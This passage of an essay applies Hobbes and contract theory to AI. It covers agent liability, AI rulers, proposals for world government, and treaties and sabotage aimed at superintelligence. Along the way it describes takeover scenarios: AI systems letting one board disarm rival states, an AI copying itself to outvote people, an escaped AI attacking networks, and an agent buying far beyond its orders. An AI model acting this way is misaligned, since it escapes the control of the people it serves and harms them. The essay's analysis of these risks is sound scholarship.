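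Other contract theories also have difficulty accommodating AI systems. Locke held that people belong to God because he made them. By the same reasoning, an AI system would belong to the people who made it and could not join a society on its own account. Rousseau's assembly and Hobbes's founding vote both give each member one vote, so an AI system admitted as a member could win by making enough copies of itself. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract in modern philosophy, required its members to be capable of a sense of justice. Hobbes requires less, since his subjects may keep the peace purely out of fear, but an AI system may not feel even that.

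### Who answers for an agent's acts

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that an overseer can represent a bridge, but the bridge cannot authorize him, so he gets his authority from its owner or governor. On this view, an AI system could have a representative but could never be responsible for anything as an author. AI agents usually act for people, however, and Hobbes did not discuss things that do this.

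Suppose a merchant sends an AI agent to buy wool and it buys a ship instead. Hobbes's rule for human agents would free the merchant from paying for the ship. The shipbuilder could sue a human agent, but an AI agent owns nothing and cannot be sued. The shipbuilder would therefore bear the loss, although the merchant chose to use the agent and was better able to control it.

Courts can avoid this by holding the merchant responsible for everything his agent does. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

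That case was easy because one company ran the chatbot on its own website. When several companies' agents rig a market together, a court may not be able to tell whose agent did what. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) suggests that public rules and logs like those of Pierucci and colleagues would give courts better evidence. They would, but legislators would still have to decide whether the developer or the user pays. They could also give an AI agent its own legal personality and a fund to pay claims, much as a company has its own assets. The shipbuilder would then recover something, but the merchant could avoid liability by acting through an agent with a very small fund.

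### States as machines, and machines as rulers

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman argues that people have lived with artificial agents for centuries, in the form of states and companies, which they built to act for them. Both can outlive any person and borrow more than any person could, and neither has feelings or a conscience of its own. Runciman calls their rise the first singularity, after the word others use for the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Hobbes had a similar idea when he opened *Leviathan* by comparing the state to an automaton, with officers for joints and reward and punishment for nerves.

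The comparison is useful because it shows that people can hold something responsible without believing it has a mind, as when a state must pay its debts or a company its fines. But states and companies act only through human beings, who can be ashamed or frightened and can refuse, like the soldiers who would not fire on a crowd. Runciman worries about what happens when states and companies use AI to replace such people, and this seems a more immediate danger than an AI system setting up its own state.

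Hobbes might still have had trouble ruling out an AI system as sovereign. In his account, subjects promise one another to obey the sovereign, who makes no covenant, so it does not matter whether a machine can keep one. A machine would also avoid some of his complaints about kings, since it has no relatives to enrich and does not die and leave a disputed succession. However, every major update would raise the question of whether the new version was still the ruler people had agreed to obey.

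Albania has tried a very limited version. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so in Hobbes's terms it was closer to a bridge with an overseer than to a minister. In December a court put the director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. Whether or not the accusation is true, even an incorruptible AI system would do little to prevent corruption if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

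By Hobbes's reasoning in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, anyone with the power to correct an AI sovereign would be the real sovereign. If engineers could retrain the AI, its subjects would have to worry about who commanded the engineers. If nobody could retrain it, they would have to live with any mistake in its design. They also could not count on the AI depending on them, because other machines might supply its electricity and repairs.

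## Whether AI calls for a power above states

A sovereign, human or machine, settles quarrels only among its own subjects. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that kings keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and he compares them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. No common power rules over these kings, but Hobbes never proposed creating one.

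Hobbes's reason was that kings still protect their subjects' work. The political scientist Hedley Bull, as Lee (2010) summarises him, added that a state is harder to destroy than a man. Bull took the point from Spinoza, who noted that a commonwealth can keep watch all night, while a single man has to sleep. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, finds a further limit on hostility in the purpose of states. People make states to stay alive, so a ruler who wastes his subjects in foreign wars defeats that purpose.

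Hobbes hoped for peace between states. He thought that the laws of nature bind sovereigns in conscience, and that leagues between commonwealths are lawful and useful while they last. In the dedication of *De Cive* he wrote that if moral philosophers had done their work as well as geometers, people would have hardly any pretext for war until the earth became too crowded. This hope relied on rulers and subjects learning their duties. He demanded much more inside a state, where he thought teaching was useless without force to back it.

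In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant thought reason pointed towards a world republic, but he settled for a league of free states, partly because states would not give up their independence. He also feared that a single world government would become a "soulless despotism". He expected this despotism to collapse eventually into anarchy, because he thought laws weaken as a government's territory grows. But with AI officials and cameras, a world government might enforce its laws as firmly ten thousand miles away as in its capital, and Kant's argument would then give no reason to expect its collapse.

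### When states are as fragile as people

The argument that AI changes Hobbes's conclusion begins with Bull's sleeping man. Suppose that a single AI project in any country could kill everyone if its makers lost control of it, or could let them disarm every other country if they kept control. A government might then guard its frontier perfectly and still lose all its subjects because of a mistake in a foreign data centre. Nuclear weapons had already made states easier to destroy, but a government can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas it cannot deter an accident.

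If states are as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, his reasoning seems to require a common power over them too. But his individuals submit because they are roughly equal, so the argument is strongest while nobody knows which state will win the race for advanced AI. A state that was clearly about to win would have little reason to submit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No one has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes and making states cooperate. An essay on the Streit Council's website cites Bostrom in discussing whether states should leave the state of nature between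 them.

Bostrom's remedy depends on who could use the invention. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, and one person in a million wanted to, police would have to stop about 8,000 people worldwide. Catching 99.9% of them would still leave eight. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer. If only governments could build the weapon, they would need a way to hold one another to an agreement, but would not need to monitor the public.

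The most advanced AI is currently closer to the second case, because few organisations can afford to train it. It would move towards the first if a model that could design a plague ran on an ordinary computer. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he accepts that the powers he describes could produce a lasting tyranny. Subjects of a world government would also have nowhere to flee and no foreign army to help them remove it. People in a single country have sometimes had such help. A Dutch army helped the English replace James II, and French and UN forces helped to remove Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire.

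### A world government that nobody voted for

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, describes how such a government could arise without a treaty. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom its systems will obey, and the obvious choice is its own board. If those systems then improved themselves fast enough, the board could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers and sabotage any later project. The board could then choose whether to share its power.

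Forethought considers this a serious possibility but does not predict it. It would require progress that is very fast, lasts a long time and depends on nobody outside the project. Today's leading companies are closely matched, which makes it somewhat less likely, although a lead of a few months could be decisive if enough progress happened in those months.

The note gives some weakly held advice for that case. It recommends a coalition of democratic governments over a company, which might obey its chief executive, and over a single government, which might turn authoritarian with nobody to oppose it. Members would have fixed, weighted votes. One vote per country would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States, while one vote per person would let a country win by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would expire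 after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat did, so that members could design something better.

The expiry date is the weakest part. By then the board would command more force than any member, and Hobbes would ask who could make it keep its promise. The members might check one another if the AI systems obeyed only a properly conducted vote, but somebody would have to build the systems that way and stop anyone from changing them later.

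Countries outside the coalition would have even less protection. Forethought would give them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly because they might otherwise steal the models or attack the project. It would still give them little voting power, citing a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That is a reason to worry about how outsiders would vote, but the coalition would rule them anyway, and colonial governments that answered only to voters at home are a poor precedent for that.

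### A law against building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, wants to stop anyone from building it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly smarter than people, so if anyone builds one, it will kill everyone. On that premise, a local ban achieves almost nothing. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because other researchers would build it slightly later.

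Yudkowsky therefore proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He says openly that force would back the treaty, but he wants its use to be predictable so that people can avoid it by obeying the rule. If North Korea built a secret data centre, he says, the great powers should first warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons.

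Yudkowsky denies that a treaty against superintelligence would need a world tyranny to enforce it. People in the 1940s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody attacked it. A treaty against nuclear weapons can still count as a success if it fails once in a generation, but on Yudkowsky's premise, a single failure with superintelligence would kill everyone. His best answer is that governments as frightened as he is would be more willing to strike. The treaty would then depend on governments sharing his premise, which many AI researchers do not share.

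The predictable force Yudkowsky describes also requires someone who can restrain the states that use it. The United States and China could threaten North Korea's data centre, but neither could bomb the other's without risking nuclear war. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay recalled Parliament's war against Charles I and objected that a state that escapes accountability becomes unpredictable itself.

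### Order by the threat of sabotage

The great powers might restrain each other without a treaty, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they are already close to doing so. If a rival races towards superintelligence and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate every other state. Either way, other governments have reason to stop the project first. They could start by spying, then corrupt a model's training, then attack the data centre's power supply and cooling, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. A data centre buried for protection would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

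Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They prefer it to a voluntary pause, which they think each side would secretly break, and to an American project to dominate the world, which China would not passively accept. The arrangement needs no world sovereign. It resembles the bargain between Weingast's farmers and merchants, who keep it because each can punish the other.

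The difficulty is Hobbes's problem of private judgment. A government can hardly mistake a nuclear explosion, but it must guess whether a rival's new data centre is running a chatbot or training a system that could rule the world. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres, and its rival's spies have a 1% chance each year of wrongly judging each one dangerous. The yearly chance of at least one false alarm is then about 18%. A government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, so fear pushes it to attack early, like Hobbes's moderate farmer.

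Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having governments agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage, keep data centres away from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Until inspections exist, intelligence services would make most decisions in secret. The other side could hold them to account by retaliating, but their own citizens might never learn what they had done. Smaller countries could not join the standoff but would still face its consequences.

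### Whether anyone can keep AI scarce

Threats of sabotage may restrain governments with a lot to lose, but not terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues would also keep powerful chips away from them. Sellers would need licences naming each chip's buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A smuggled chip could detect that it had crossed a border and lock itself.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that this could work for long. Bombs need enriched uranium, but the main techniques of AI are widely known, and openly available models trail the best ones by only months. To keep capable AI scarce, a government would therefore have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow with each new technology, and object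 that governments often impose them by emergency decree, without the usual democratic checks. They also call the approach brittle, because a single discovery that made training cheap would defeat it.

They would rather make society harder to hurt by repairing software faster, protecting hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate and that the American government is bad at such cooperation. Cooperation across borders is no easier. *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that more than 90 parties have signed a UN convention against cybercrime, but only three have ratified it, and it needs 40. Yet in one week of November 2026, police from nine countries seized 235 servers from criminals, so states can enforce some rules together without a world police force.

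Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest for harms that a country can survive and learn from. It doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's argument, because no one would survive the disaster he warns about.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once got as far as voting on a power above states. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the mines. It would license and inspect the rest, and do its own research. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

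An earlier draft, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had said little about punishment. It would have spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have about a year's warning before it could build a bomb. Baruch thought this too weak. He wanted swift and certain penalties, and insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

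Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself, so a great power that cheated would be the judge in its own cause. Without the veto, a majority of the Council could have authorised a war against the Soviet Union, and in 1946 most members were friendly to the United States. Hobbes would have recognised the American point that a rule means little if the offender can cancel the punishment, and the Soviet point that whoever controls the punishment is sovereign.

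The Americans and the Soviets also disagreed about the order of the steps. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, keeping the veto. The Americans would then have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, while under Baruch's plan the Soviets had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Neither side would perform its part first. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

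Giving up the point about the veto might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing, since punishing a great power meant war whatever the treaty's terms. The UN also had no army to carry out such a punishment. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on the history of such schemes, notes that UN members promised in Article 43 of the Charter to negotiate agreements placing forces at the Security Council's disposal, but have never concluded one. An authority without a veto would have had to rely on American force, which nobody could have used against the United States.

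A Baruch Plan for AI would put data centres under international control, as the 1946 plan would have done with uranium mines, and would face the same dispute over who disarms first. It would also have to take the data centres from private companies. Governments were negotiating over atomic weapons within a year of Hiroshima, but no AI disaster has yet frightened them as much as the bomb did.

### What exists in late 2026

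No international body has anything like the powers that Baruch proposed, but the United States and China have agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day but referred to "AI" rather than "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

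Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower than the first, since it does not cover minor actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

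On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation but has not offered to put Chinese data centres under foreign inspection. The two governments still disagree about American limits on chip sales, and their leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

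The incident channel could be useful even without a sovereign to back it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. If an American AI system escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick warning might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate. That would help two governments that both want peace but doubt each other, like the farmers in the assurance game. It would do little against a government that meant to win the race, and such a government could use the channel to lie. The promise about military decisions is even harder to rely on, because a drone whose targets were approved by a person looks much the same from outside as one that chose its own.
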